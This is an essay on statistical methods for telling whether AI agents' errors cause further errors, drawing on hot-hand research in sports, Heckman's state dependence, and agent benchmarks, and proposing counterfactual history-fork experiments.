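The same test would work for people who supervise AI agents. An operator who restarts an agent after two consecutive errors is assuming that a third is much more likely. The operator could write down the probability of an error before each step, and an evaluator could compare these predictions with how often the agent errs when nobody restarts it. If the operator expects an error 60% of the time after two errors and the true rate is 25%, the operator is probably restarting the agent too often, even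 though its errors may well be streaky.

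## Separating streaks from differences between episodes

People may also overestimate streaks because the records they remember mix strong players with weak ones, or easy tasks with hard ones. Errors cluster in such a mixture even if no error affects the next. Shuffling within episodes controls for these differences, but many published findings about AI models come from pooled data that nobody has shuffled.

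### One dataset, three answers

Suppose an evaluator collects a very large number of ten-turn episodes. The agent errs on 10% of turns in half of them and on 50% of turns in the other half, and the turns are independent within every episode. The evaluator could calculate the streak gap for *k* = 1 in three ways:

| Method | Streak gap |
|---|---|
| Pool the turns from all episodes | +19 points |
| Calculate the gap in each episode and average the gaps | −11 points |
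| Correct that average by shuffling within each episode | 0 |

In the pooled data, the error rate is 43% after an error and 24% after a good turn. Hard episodes supply 83% of the turns that follow an error but only 36% of the turns that follow a good one, so an error is a sign that the episode is probably hard. Averaging the gaps within episodes avoids this problem but introduces the streak selection bias of −1/(*n* − 1), or −11 points. An evaluator who only pooled the data might report that errors make further errors more likely, and one who only averaged the gaps might report that the agent becomes more careful after a mistake. Both reports would be wrong, because within an episode an error does not change the chance of an error on the next turn.

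The size of the pooled gap follows from how much the error rates differ. If *m* is the average error rate and *v* is the variance of the rate across episodes, then with independent turns

pooled gap = *v* / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

Here *v* is 0.04 and *m* is 0.3, which gives 0.04/0.21, or 19 points. The length and number of episodes do not appear in the formula, so collecting more data does not shrink the false gap. The gap is smaller when error rates differ less between episodes. For example, a mixture of episodes with error rates of 40% and 60% produces a gap of 4 points.

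In the pooled data, an error also becomes more likely as the run of errors before it gets longer. The error rate is 30% on the first turn, 43% on the second turn if the first was an error, 48% after two errors and 50% after three. The rate rises only because each further error makes it more likely that the episode is one of the hard ones, and it levels off at 50%, the error rate in hard episodes. A developer could easily mistake this pattern for an agent getting more and more stuck.

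A quick check is to compare turns that are further apart. In this example, an error on the first turn predicts an error on the tenth exactly as well as it predicts one on the second. If the first error had an effect that faded, it would predict the tenth turn less well. This check cannot distinguish carry-over that lasts for the rest of the episode from a difference between episodes.

### Two free-throw shooters

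Pooling can even reverse the direction of an effect, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Wardrop (1995), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Hot Hand in Basketball*, found an example in data that Tversky and Gilovich had used against the hot hand. The data covered pairs of free throws by nine Boston Celtics players over two seasons. For two of the players, the success rates on the second shot were:

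| Player | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Bird | 251 of 285 (88%) | 48 of 53 (91%) |
| Rick Robey | 54 of 91 (59%) | 49 of 80 (61%) |
| Both together | 305 of 376 (81%) | 97 of 133 (73%) |

Each player did slightly better after a miss, but their combined success rate was 8 percentage points higher after a hit. This happened because Bird was a much better shooter, and he took 76% of the second shots that followed a hit but only 40% of those that followed a miss. Streak selection bias doesn't affect this comparison, because each pair of shots contributes exactly one second shot to the table.

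With all nine players pooled, the success rate was 78.9% after a hit and 74.3% after a miss, a statistically significant difference. Taken individually, four players shot better after a hit and five after a miss, and none of these differences was convincing.

Tversky and Gilovich asked 100 basketball fans whether a player is more likely to make the second free throw after making the first, and 68 said yes. Wardrop suggests that these fans were reporting a pattern they had really seen. A fan can't remember a separate table for each of several thousand players, and so probably has something like the pooled table in mind. The same could be true of someone who has read hundreds of agent transcripts from different tasks. This explanation is a conjecture, but the reversal in the data follows from arithmetic.

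### Heckman's urns

Economists met the same problem when they studied employment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later. Unemployment may itself reduce their chances of employment, which Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, called true state dependence. Or the people who lose jobs may have had poorer chances from the start, which he called spurious state dependence. A programme that prevents a spell of unemployment now will reduce later unemployment only if there is true state dependence.

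He illustrated the explanations with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for experiencing the event. If people have urns with different mixtures and put each ball back after drawing it, someone who has drawn many reds will probably draw more, although no draw changes the mixture. If everyone starts with identical urns and each red draw adds more red balls, past draws do change the chances of later ones. In a third case, some of the balls are replaced at random after every draw, whatever its colour. Past draws then help to predict the next one, but older draws help less.

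A small change to these urns shows a limit of every method that uses only the order of outcomes. Suppose each urn starts with one red and one black ball, and every draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. Red, red, black then has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, black, red has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In longer sequences, too, all orders of the same outcomes are equally likely. A permutation test would therefore not detect that every draw affects all later ones. The sequences are statistically identical to those from unchanging urns with different mixtures. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs to know whether the urns started out the same.

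Heckman applied his model to three years of survey data on 198 married American women aged 45 to 59. Most had worked in all three years or in none. His counts imply that women who worked in one year had a 91% chance of working in the next, compared with 10% for women who had not. When he ignored unmeasured differences between the women, the estimated effect of recent work was 1.46 on his model's scale. When he allowed for them, it fell to 0.136 in his most general model and 0.273 in the version he preferred, so ignoring them had inflated the effect roughly five to ten times. The evidence for the remaining effect was weak, and he found no such effect among women aged 30 to 44.

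### Comparing the remedies

Shuffling within episodes makes the fewest assumptions, but episodes with few errors contribute little evidence. In the 10%/50% example, the result therefore mostly describes the hard episodes. Shuffling can also remove real dependence, as the modified urn shows. If an error on the first turn raises the error rate for the rest of the episode, most of the effect looks like a difference between episodes.

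Rerunning the same task many times can reveal dependence between turns that shuffling hides. If the same model starts the same task 20 times under identical conditions, differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain why some runs have far more errors than others. With ten independent turns and a 50% error rate, about two thirds of the runs should have between four and six errors. If most runs have either one error or nine, something during the runs made them diverge.

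Reruns also make pooling safer. The evaluator can pool the turns from all 20 reruns of one task, calculate the gap for that task, and then average across tasks. With ten-turn episodes, this reduces the streak selection bias from 11 points to about half a point. The method fails if reruns differ for outside reasons, such as a faulty server in some runs, and it costs 20 times as much as running each task once.

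*Fixed effects* do something similar in a regression. The evaluator predicts each outcome from the previous one and gives every episode its own intercept, which absorbs that episode's average error rate. Heckman recommended individual intercepts for this reason. In short episodes, however, the intercepts bring back the Nickell bias, so a linear regression of this kind gives a gap of −11 points in the 10%/50% example. As with the streak gap, the evaluator can correct the estimate by running the same regression on shuffled data.

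*Random effects* replace the separate intercepts with an assumed distribution of error rates across episodes, such as a bell curve. The evaluator then estimates the spread of that distribution together with the carry-over. This uses every episode, including those without errors, but if the assumed distribution is wrong, the estimate of carry-over can be wrong too.

The first observation causes a further difficulty, which many econometric papers call the initial conditions problem. *Transition Probabilities and Moment Restrictions in Dynamic Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2023) describes it as the difficulty of specifying how the first outcomes depend on each individual's underlying tendency. In the 10%/50% example, 83% of the episodes that begin with an error are hard, compared with 36% of those that begin with a good turn. If the evaluator takes the first outcome as given and assumes that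 half the episodes in each group are hard, the later difference between the groups can appear in the model only as carry-over.

Evaluators are usually better placed than economists to solve this problem. Heckman had no full record of the women's earlier careers and had to predict their past experience from their education, region and family background. An evaluator who has the whole episode can include the first turn in the model and give it the same underlying error rate as the later turns. The problem returns if the log starts in the middle of a conversation or if the agent has stored memory from an earlier one.

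*Conditional logit* removes the episode's error rate from the calculation altogether. Let the log-odds of an error be *a* after a good turn and *a* + *γ* after an error, where *a* differs between episodes and *γ* measures the carry-over. Now compare two four-turn sequences, with G for a good turn and E for an error: GGEE and GEGE. Both start with a good turn, end with an error and contain two errors. In both, two turns follow a good turn and one follows an error. When the evaluator divides one probability by the other, everything that involves *a* therefore cancels:

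P(GGEE) / P(GEGE) = e^*γ*

If GGEE occurs 200 times and GEGE 100 times, an error doubles the odds of another error, whatever mixture of easy and hard episodes produced the sequences. The same comparison works for EEGG and EGEG. In longer episodes, the evaluator compares all orders with the same first turn, last turn and number of errors.

*Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (Honoré and Weidner, 2020) traces this approach to work by David Cox in 1958 and Gary Chamberlain in 1985. The approach is closely related to the permutation test. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) explains that reordering the outcomes leaves the total contribution of the individual effects unchanged. The permutation test fixes only the number of errors, which is enough to test whether *γ* is zero. Fixing the first and last turns as well makes it possible to estimate *γ*.

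The method discards much of the data. Only 25% of four-turn episodes with a 50% error rate have one of the four useful orders, and 3% of those with a 10% error rate do. The method also assumes that an error multiplies the odds of another by the same factor in every episode. Doubling the odds raises a 10% error rate to 18% and a 50% error rate to 67%, so the result cannot be converted into a single streak gap.

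Conditional logit generally stops working when the evaluator adds other variables, such as the difficulty of each turn. One solution is to compare only turns where those variables have the same values. Honoré and Weidner found another, a set of equations that hold whatever each episode's intercept is and that need at least four observed turns per episode.

Except for reruns, all these remedies in their basic form assume that an episode's underlying error rate stays constant. Heckman found that the unmeasured differences between the women slowly faded, with a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. With a constant intercept, the carry-over estimate would have included part of that pattern.

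### Staying wrong in a code-breaking game

These problems affect how to read published findings about persistent errors in language models. *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on a game of finding a secret three-digit code. In each round, the model proposes a code and tests it with up to three "verifiers". Each verifier reports whether the code passes a hidden rule, such as whether two digits are equal, which the model has to work out. The researchers used a second model to extract the player's conclusions about each rule and compare them with the actual rule.

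After a model's first wrong conclusion about a rule, its next conclusion about the same rule was also wrong roughly 65–70% of the time. Among models that were still wrong, the probability of another wrong conclusion rose each round and approached 100% by the fifth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that after several wrong rounds a model almost completely loses the ability to correct the error.

The first figure has no comparison group. If a rule is so hard that a model gets it wrong 67% of the time whatever it concluded before, the figure would be the same without any carry-over. To measure dependence, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model is wrong after a correct conclusion about an equally hard rule.

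The rise towards 100% could come from sorting, as in the 10%/50% example. Suppose 60% of first errors are hard to correct and have a 98% chance of staying wrong in each round, while the other 40% are easy to correct and have a 20% chance. Among the errors still uncorrected, the overall chance of staying wrong would be 67% in the first round, 89% in the second, 96% in the third and 98% in the fifth. It would rise because most of the easy errors were corrected early, even though no individual error became harder to correct.

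The paper's counts imply that when a model stated another conclusion after its first error, the new conclusion was also wrong 42% of the time for GPT-o4-mini-high and 83% of the time for Mistral 8B. Across all eight models the figure was 67%, which matches the reported range. If each model had kept its own rate throughout, differences between models would have raised the overall figure only to about 76% by the fifth round, so something else must explain the rest of the rise. Some rules may be much harder than others, since the games had three levels of difficulty and a verifier could have between two and nine possible rules. Repeating a wrong conclusion may also make a model more likely to keep it.

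Repeating games with the same code and verifiers would help to separate these explanations. The researchers could check whether a model's chance of correcting a particular rule falls with each wrong round. Even then, the later rounds would differ between games, so a model that is still wrong in round five may have asked less useful questions.

### Off-path tool calls

Repeated runs strengthen the evidence from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 realistic tasks that agents carry out with tools such as email, calendars and databases. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that for most models, more frequent tool-call errors went with a lower success rate. Hard tasks could cause both, so the correlation does not show that the errors led to the failures.

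*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed runs from 22 models that had each attempted every task three times. In 515 of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families had used it. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls from combinations with mixed results, a call to a non-canonical tool raised the probability that the next call would also be non-canonical by 22.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 25.2). The baseline rate was 18.1%.

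Differences between models or tasks cannot explain this result, because the regression gave each run its own intercept. This also allowed for some runs being off the path more often than others. With about 24 pairs per run, the Nickell bias would lower the estimate by roughly 4 points or slightly more, so the true link is probably stronger than 22.7 points.

The intercepts do not remove changes within a run. An agent that decides to look something up in an unusual application may need four calls to do it. All four would count as off-path, even though they follow from one decision and the first need not have disrupted the others. The measure also uses only tool names, so it counts a valid alternative route as a deviation.

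Lee describes the deviations as self-reinforcing and compounding until the run fails. The estimate supports only a weak form of this claim. If each call depended only on the one before, the effect of a single deviation would shrink to about 5 percentage points after two calls and 1 after three, and it would lead to about 0.3 further off-path calls in total. Larger or longer-lasting effects are possible, but a link between neighbouring calls is not enough to show them.

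Successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task used canonical tools to a similar extent through the first half of the run. A small gap became statistically significant only 75% of the way through, and it was clear by the end. Judging by tool choice alone, an early wrong turn does not seem to have decided most of these runs.

### Predicting which run will fail

If early errors usually led an agent towards failure, a monitor should be able to recognise a failing run soon after it starts. Published monitors appear to do this well. Their usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and recent papers often report 0.85 to 0.94.

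*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a predictor can reach such scores without using any information from the run. In its example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that rates every run of the first task at 10% risk of failure and every run of the second at 90% has an AUROC of 0.90. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.5 because those runs all receive the same rating.

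The same thing happens in full datasets. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the pooled score involve runs of different tasks or by different models. On about 80,000 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. A predictor that did examine the runs had these scores:

| Turns observed | All runs pooled | Same model and task |
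|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On a second dataset, from a stronger model, the predictor stayed at chance within tasks even after 20 turns. Existing monitors did no better early on, and neither did predictors that used the model's internal activations. Across 17 models, the more capable models' failures were harder to predict, although those models also differed in other ways.

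The rise from 0.52 to 0.65 shows that runs of the same task gradually separate. This would happen if errors carried over, but also if new, unrelated errors kept occurring, because a predictor that has seen more of the run has seen more of the errors that will decide the outcome. The weak early scores also do not rule out dependence between neighbouring turns. An agent might make three related mistakes and then recover, which would be a real streak with no effect on the final result.

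These within-task comparisons use only tasks with both successes and failures. If a model fails a task 10% of the time, three attempts have a 27% chance of including both results, compared with 75% for a task that it fails half the time. The findings therefore apply mainly to tasks near the limit of what a model can do reliably. Running more attempts per task brings in more of the easy and hard tasks. With ten attempts, the chance for the task failed 10% of the time rises to 65%.

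The within-task score is the relevant one for deciding whether to stop a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget and found that stopping runs early began to help only when that score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Lee had estimated that restarting the third of runs with the least canonical tool use would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. But that estimate assumes that restarted runs would use canonical tools as much as successful runs do, and it applies the rule at 75% of the run, a point an operator can't identify until the run has ended. A run's final length can also be evidence of how it went. In the tests by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, one monitor scored 0.63 when it checked runs at 25% of their final length but only 0.57 when it checked them after a fixed number of turns.

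## Allowing for changes within an episode

Shuffling within an episode removes the effect of differences between episodes, but not the effect of changes within an episode. The chance model requires independent turns and a constant error rate, and a permutation test can reject it if either condition fails. If the error rate rises during an episode, errors will cluster near the end even if no error causes another.

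### A rising error rate

Suppose an agent errs on 10% of turns in the first half of a 20-turn episode and on 50% in the second half, with all turns independent. Over many such episodes, the error rate is 43% after an error and 26% after a good turn. On average, one error falls in the first half and five in the second. Shuffling the turns spreads these six errors over the whole episode, about three in each half, so the shuffled copy usually looks less streaky than the original. A stratified permutation test on 100 of these episodes would therefore almost certainly reject the chance model, even though the turns are independent. A regression with a separate intercept for each episode has the same weakness.

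Smaller changes produce a much smaller gap. If the error rate rises from 15% to 25% at the halfway point, the gap is only 1.4 percentage points. An evaluator can calculate the average error rate at each turn number and work out how large a gap that trend would produce.

This check fails if the change comes at different times in different episodes. Suppose the jump from 10% to 50% is equally likely to come after any turn. The error rates after an error and after a good turn are still 43% and 26%, a gap of 17 points, but the average error rate across episodes now rises smoothly from the first turn to the last. If every episode really had that smooth rise, the gap would be about 6 points. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the trend explains only about a third of the observed gap.

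No success rate is perfectly constant. *A couple of thoughts regarding the hot hand fallacy fallacy* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, points out that basketball players improve with practice, experience and coaching. With enough data, a permutation test would reject the chance model for almost any player, so how far the results depart from that model is more informative than the rejection.

### Which changes count as carry-over

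Later steps are often harder than earlier ones. This is not carry-over, because the later steps would be just as hard if the earlier ones had gone differently.

The context also gets longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. This counts as carry-over if the evaluator wants to know whether long conversations make a model less reliable, but not if the question is whether errors cause further errors, because good turns lengthen the context too. However, an error may add extra text by triggering error messages and retries, and the effect of that text is a consequence of the error. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

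A user, or a model playing the user in a test, may react to the last answer, for example by impatiently repeating the question or leaving out details after a bad one. A company predicting how its product will perform should count this reaction as carry-over, since a better answer would have led to a different next message, but a researcher studying whether a model's own mistakes impair its judgement should not count it.

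Finally, one failed action can make the next steps impossible. Suppose an agent has to log in and then complete nine more steps. The login fails 10% of the time, and no later step can succeed without it. If the login works, each later step has an independent 5% chance of failing. Across many episodes, the error rate is 73% immediately after an error and 5% after a successful step. The failed login caused the later failures, so they count towards the damage that one error can do, but they do not show that the agent became more prone to mistakes. Removing the error from the transcript would not help, whereas a second login attempt might. An evaluator studying the agent's judgement should leave the impossible steps unscored.

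### Streaks in real games

Players and defenders also react to streaks in basketball games. The 1985 hot-hand study acknowledged that shots vary in difficulty, but assumed that each was a random draw from the player's usual mix. If so, the variation would not distort the test for streaks, because the chance of success before each draw would always be the same.

In *Heat Check*, Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein (2014) showed that this assumption is false. They analysed over 83,000 shots from the 2012–13 NBA season, in 15 arenas where cameras recorded the positions of the players and the ball 25 times a second. Players who had made one more of their last four shots took the next one from about seven inches farther away, with the nearest defender about half an inch closer. They were also 1.4 percentage points more likely to take their team's next shot.

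The researchers then built a regression model to predict whether each shot would go in, based on the shot's location and type, the defenders' positions, the state of the game and the player's identity. They measured how "hot" a player was by subtracting the predicted success rate on the last four shots from the actual rate. Without an adjustment for the difficulty of the next shot, hot players were slightly less likely to make it, though not significantly. After the adjustment, each additional success in the last four shots raised the probability of making the next by 0.53 percentage points, compared with an average success rate of about 45%.

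This estimate depends on how heat is measured. When the researchers used the raw success rate on the last four shots, but still adjusted for the difficulty of the next one, they found a significant effect in the opposite direction. They attribute this to conditions that last for several shots, such as a short defender. But a perfect model of difficulty would already account for the defender's height, so the reversal suggests that theirs is incomplete. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because a single shot is a noisy sign of a player's form.

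Baseball gives the defending team fewer ways to respond to a hot player. Green and Zwiebel argue that a basketball team can move defenders towards a hot player until that player is no more likely to score than anyone else, whereas a baseball team cannot. Zwiebel's example was Kobe Bryant, whose career shooting percentage was around the league average despite his great ability. In *Hot Hand Fallacy*, Green and Zwiebel (2018) found strong evidence of hot streaks in all ten baseball statistics they examined. They used over a million data points from 12 seasons, according to The Stanford Daily's *Researchers investigate hot streaks in sports*. A player's hot and normal performance differed by between half and one standard deviation of ability across players.

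The baseball results show that recent performance predicts later performance, but not that one success causes another. A minor injury that lasted several games could produce the same pattern. Still, the contrast between the two sports is a warning to evaluators that users' reactions can hide dependence in the outcome sequence. If a user responds to a bad answer by asking something easier, the model's next answer may be good even though the error made the model more likely to fail.

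Pelechrinis and Winston adapted the permutation test to shots of unequal difficulty, using about 200,000 shots from each of two NBA seasons. They trained a neural network on each season to predict every shot in the other from its distance and type, the nearest defender, the player and the moments before the shot. They then simulated each shot as an independent event with its predicted probability, instead of shuffling the real outcomes. Finally, they compared each player's actual success rate after *k* hits with the simulated rate, and corrected for any tendency of the network to overrate or underrate that player.

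| Hits in a row | Players classed as hot, out of 153 | Average effect among them | Average effect among all 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1.5 points | −1.4 points |
| 2 | 30 | +2.7 points | −1.9 points |
| 3 | 29 | +4.4 points | −2.7 points |
| 4 | 41 | +5.8 points | −2.2 points |

At the 5% level, a valid test would class about eight players as hot by chance. But the p-values in the paper appear too small. After a single hit, Kemba Walker's success rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than expected, with a p-value below 0.001. He took 333 such shots, so luck alone gives his success rate a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. The test seems to allow for variation between the simulations but not for luck in the real shots, so many of the players it classes as hot may have been lucky.

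When Pelechrinis and Winston shuffled the outcomes within each game and ignored shot difficulty, none of the 153 players appeared hot. This would happen if players took harder shots after a hit. A changing success rate can therefore hide real streaks as well as create apparent ones.

The negative average in the last column is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to regression to the mean, but that would bring players back to their predicted success rate, not below it. Defenders may have tried harder in ways the data did not capture. For example, Bocskocsky and colleagues point out that the cameras did not track defenders' arms.

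### Remedies, from strongest to weakest

The best protection is to randomise the order of the turns before each episode. This is possible when the items are independent, such as unrelated questions, even if they differ greatly in difficulty. If the answers do not influence one another and position has no effect, randomising makes every order of the outcomes equally likely, so the permutation test is valid. Each episode needs its own random order, because a single order used throughout might happen to put the hard items together.

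An item's position may still affect accuracy. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) tested 14 vision-language models by asking up to 16 questions about an image, in three random orders. Earlier questions helped the models use the image to answer later ones. Blocking this help lowered accuracy by 0.7 points at positions 2 to 5 and by 2.3 points at positions 11 to 16. Randomising the order makes such an effect easy to detect, because the items are then equally hard on average at every position.

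The evaluator can also compare random orders with grouped ones. *CAPE* (2025) gave models a personality questionnaire with the questions in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating between traits. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo hardly changed, but those for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when questions were grouped by trait. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the influence of earlier answers also varies with the system prompt and between releases of a model, so an evaluator should not assume that one model's result applies to another.

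When the evaluator cannot change a task's order, the next best method is to run a fixed script many times and compare the same turn across runs. For example, the evaluator compares the error rate at turn 15 between runs in which turn 14 was an error and runs in which it was good. Both groups receive the same message at the same position. In the two-halves example, the error rate at turn 15 is 50% in both groups, so the gap is correctly zero. The evaluator repeats this for every turn and averages the gaps. To get a p-value, they shuffle each turn's scores across runs rather than shuffling turns within a run.

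This comparison also avoids the streak selection bias, because the outcome of turn 15 cannot affect which group a run belongs to. Like any comparison of reruns, it can mislead if some runs differ from others throughout. It requires turn 15 to be the same task in every run. Agents choose their own steps, and a run may reach turn 60 only because it went badly, so the evaluator may need to match runs by subtask instead of turn number.

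If neither method is possible, the evaluator can divide the turns into difficulty classes and shuffle only within each class. The classes must be based on information available before the model replies, such as the type of tool the task requires. In the two-halves example, shuffling each half separately would keep one error in the first half and five in the second, which would remove the false gap. Coarse classes remove only part of a steady trend. If the error rate rose steadily from 10% to 50%, shuffling within halves would reduce the false gap from about 6 points to less than 2.

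Shorter blocks remove more of the trend, but they also remove any carry-over that lasts longer than a block. *"Hot Hand" on Strike* found no dependence between consecutive rolls within single games of professional bowling. A positive link appeared and grew stronger when the analysis pooled rolls across tournaments, seasons and careers. The paper concludes that the success rate varies between games and that one roll does not affect the next. *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand* (Yaari and Eisenmann, 2011) tentatively favoured a similar explanation for five seasons of NBA free throws, that players have better and worse periods. But carry-over that lasted for the rest of a game would look the same as a change in the success rate.

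The weakest method is to predict each turn's probability of success and simulate independent outcomes, as Pelechrinis and Winston did. It works with almost any data, but it needs accurate predictions. Suppose the predicted error rates for the two halves are 20% and 40%, when the true rates are 10% and 50%. The predictions correctly identify the harder half, but the simulations give a gap of only 4 points, so the evaluator would attribute the other 13 points to dependence that does not exist. Correcting the average prediction would not help, because it is already right.

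Adding more predictors can make the carry-over from an error look smaller than it is. If an error produces a long error message, a statistical model that estimates difficulty from context length will attribute part of the carry-over to difficulty. An evaluator who wants to measure the full effect of an error should leave out any predictor that the error could have changed.

### Why performance falls in multi-turn conversations

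Several experiments have compared how well models perform when given a task all at once and over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. In one, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then reveals over several turns how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the information arrived gradually.

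For two of the models, the researchers compared five ways of giving the same information:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

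*Average success rates (%) on four pass-or-fail tasks.*

Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by only about 2 points, so it cannot explain the drop. Repeating everything at the end helped, which suggests that models had trouble combining information from different turns. But the success rate was still 14 to 18 points lower than when the same pieces came in a single message. Either the length of the earlier conversation or what the model had already written in it must have caused the remaining loss. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete answer too early and then relied on it.

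They also split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models did much worse once an instruction was split in two, and splitting it further made little difference. The length of the context is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in conversations this short, since it would have made performance fall gradually with each added turn.

The design does not separate the model's reactions from the user's. A second model played the user, choosing and wording each new piece of information in response to the conversation so far, so two runs of the same instruction could contain different user messages. The gap between a model's best and worst runs reportedly more than doubled, to about 50 points. The increase is weaker evidence that conversations diverged than it seems, because on a pass-or-fail task the gap also grows when the success rate falls from near 100% towards 50%.

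Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame unclear user messages. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from over 90% to 48.5% even when they presented the pieces in a logical order, which rules out disordered information as the cause. When another model read the conversation and rewrote the user's request as one complete message, GPT-5.2's success rate rose to 72.6%. A system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation barely helped GPT-4o-mini.

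The improvement does not show that unclear messages were the cause. The model that carried out the task received only the rewritten request, so the rewrite also removed its earlier answers and shortened the context. One rule the rewriting system learned was to ignore the AI's responses. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the pieces were also clear enough for models to succeed when given all of them at once.

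Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effect of the model's replies from that of the user's reactions. They tested five models and found that the drop persisted in newer ones, from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 points for Qwen3-14B. When they replayed the user's recorded messages exactly but replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", the average score rose by 2.7 points. A smaller test, with replacements as long as the original replies, indicated that the shorter context did not cause this rise.

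The increase was small compared with the average drop of about 19 points, but the replacement removed useful replies along with harmful ones. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 13 points on programming tasks. Replaying the messages also excludes any effect the model's replies have on what the user writes next. In a real conversation, a different answer might have led the user to correct a misunderstanding or ask something else, so the total effect of earlier replies could be larger or smaller than the replay estimate.

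## Changing the history by experiment

When Li and colleagues replayed a user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies, they no longer had to infer the effect of those replies from the order of the outcomes. They changed the replies and observed the result. An evaluator can test for carry-over in the same way, by giving a model the same next task after two different histories and comparing how often it fails:

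effect = P(bad outcome after the history with an error) − P(bad outcome after the history without it)

Suppose an agent is about to make its eleventh tool call. In one version of the transcript, the tenth call used a wrong file path, and in the other the path was right. If the agent errs in 90 of 300 continuations from the first version and 60 of 300 from the second, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Both versions have the same task at the same position in the episode, so neither unequal difficulty nor a rising error rate can explain the difference. Streak selection bias doesn't arise either, because the evaluator chooses the history before the outcome occurs.

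The result applies only to that kind of error at that point in the task. A wrong file path may do harm only if the next step uses the file, so the evaluator needs to repeat the comparison at many points.

### Running the experiment

1. Choose the *fork points*, where the two histories will diverge, by a rule that ignores what happened afterwards. For example, take a random turn from every recorded run.
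2. Prepare two histories for each fork point that differ only in the error.
3. Restore the environment, including files, databases and accounts, before every continuation.
4. Run many continuations from each history in random order, so that a server fault or a change of model version is equally likely to affect either history.
5. Calculate the difference at each fork point and average the differences.

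Restoring the environment is the hardest step in experiments on agents. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for finding the action that caused a failure, repeats every recorded action from the start and checks that each observation matches the original exactly. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue.

The protocol also includes a placebo, which keeps the agent's original action and regenerates only what follows. Suppose an agent fails half the time from a certain point. An evaluator who picks a failed run, changes one action and sees half of the reruns succeed might credit the change, but about half would also have succeeded with the original action. The evaluator therefore has to compare reruns of the changed action with reruns of the original action, not with the recorded result.

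One continuation from each history is weak evidence about any one fork point. If a model succeeds half the time whatever the history, a quarter of the pairs will show a failure after the first history and a success after the second, and another quarter will show the opposite. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoided this randomness by always using the model's most likely next word. Their agent did household tasks in a text-based simulation, and at one point the software showed it an outdated observation. They compared runs where the agent then took a fresh look at its surroundings with runs where it didn't. Across 106 tasks, the fresh look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The outcome therefore changed in 27 tasks, although the success rate rose by only 6.6 percentage points.

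The fork point, not the continuation, is the unit of analysis. Suppose the error rate is 20% without an earlier error and averages 30% with one, but the effect varies between fork points with a standard deviation of 15 points. An evaluator who can afford 2,000 continuations could divide them in several ways:

| Fork points | Continuations per history at each | Standard error of the average effect |
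|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.1 points |

Treating all 2,000 continuations as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points in every row. With ten fork points, this would make the estimate look more than twice as precise as it is. Adding fork points usually improves the estimate more than adding continuations at each one, unless the evaluator cares only about the points already chosen.

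### Length and neutral edits

Inserting an error can lengthen a history or disrupt it in other ways, so the comparison history should have the same length. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small code models solved 6.1 percentage points fewer problems when the prompt contained their own failed attempt. Adding a similar amount of code from solved examples made no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. But the examples were both correct and from other tasks, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

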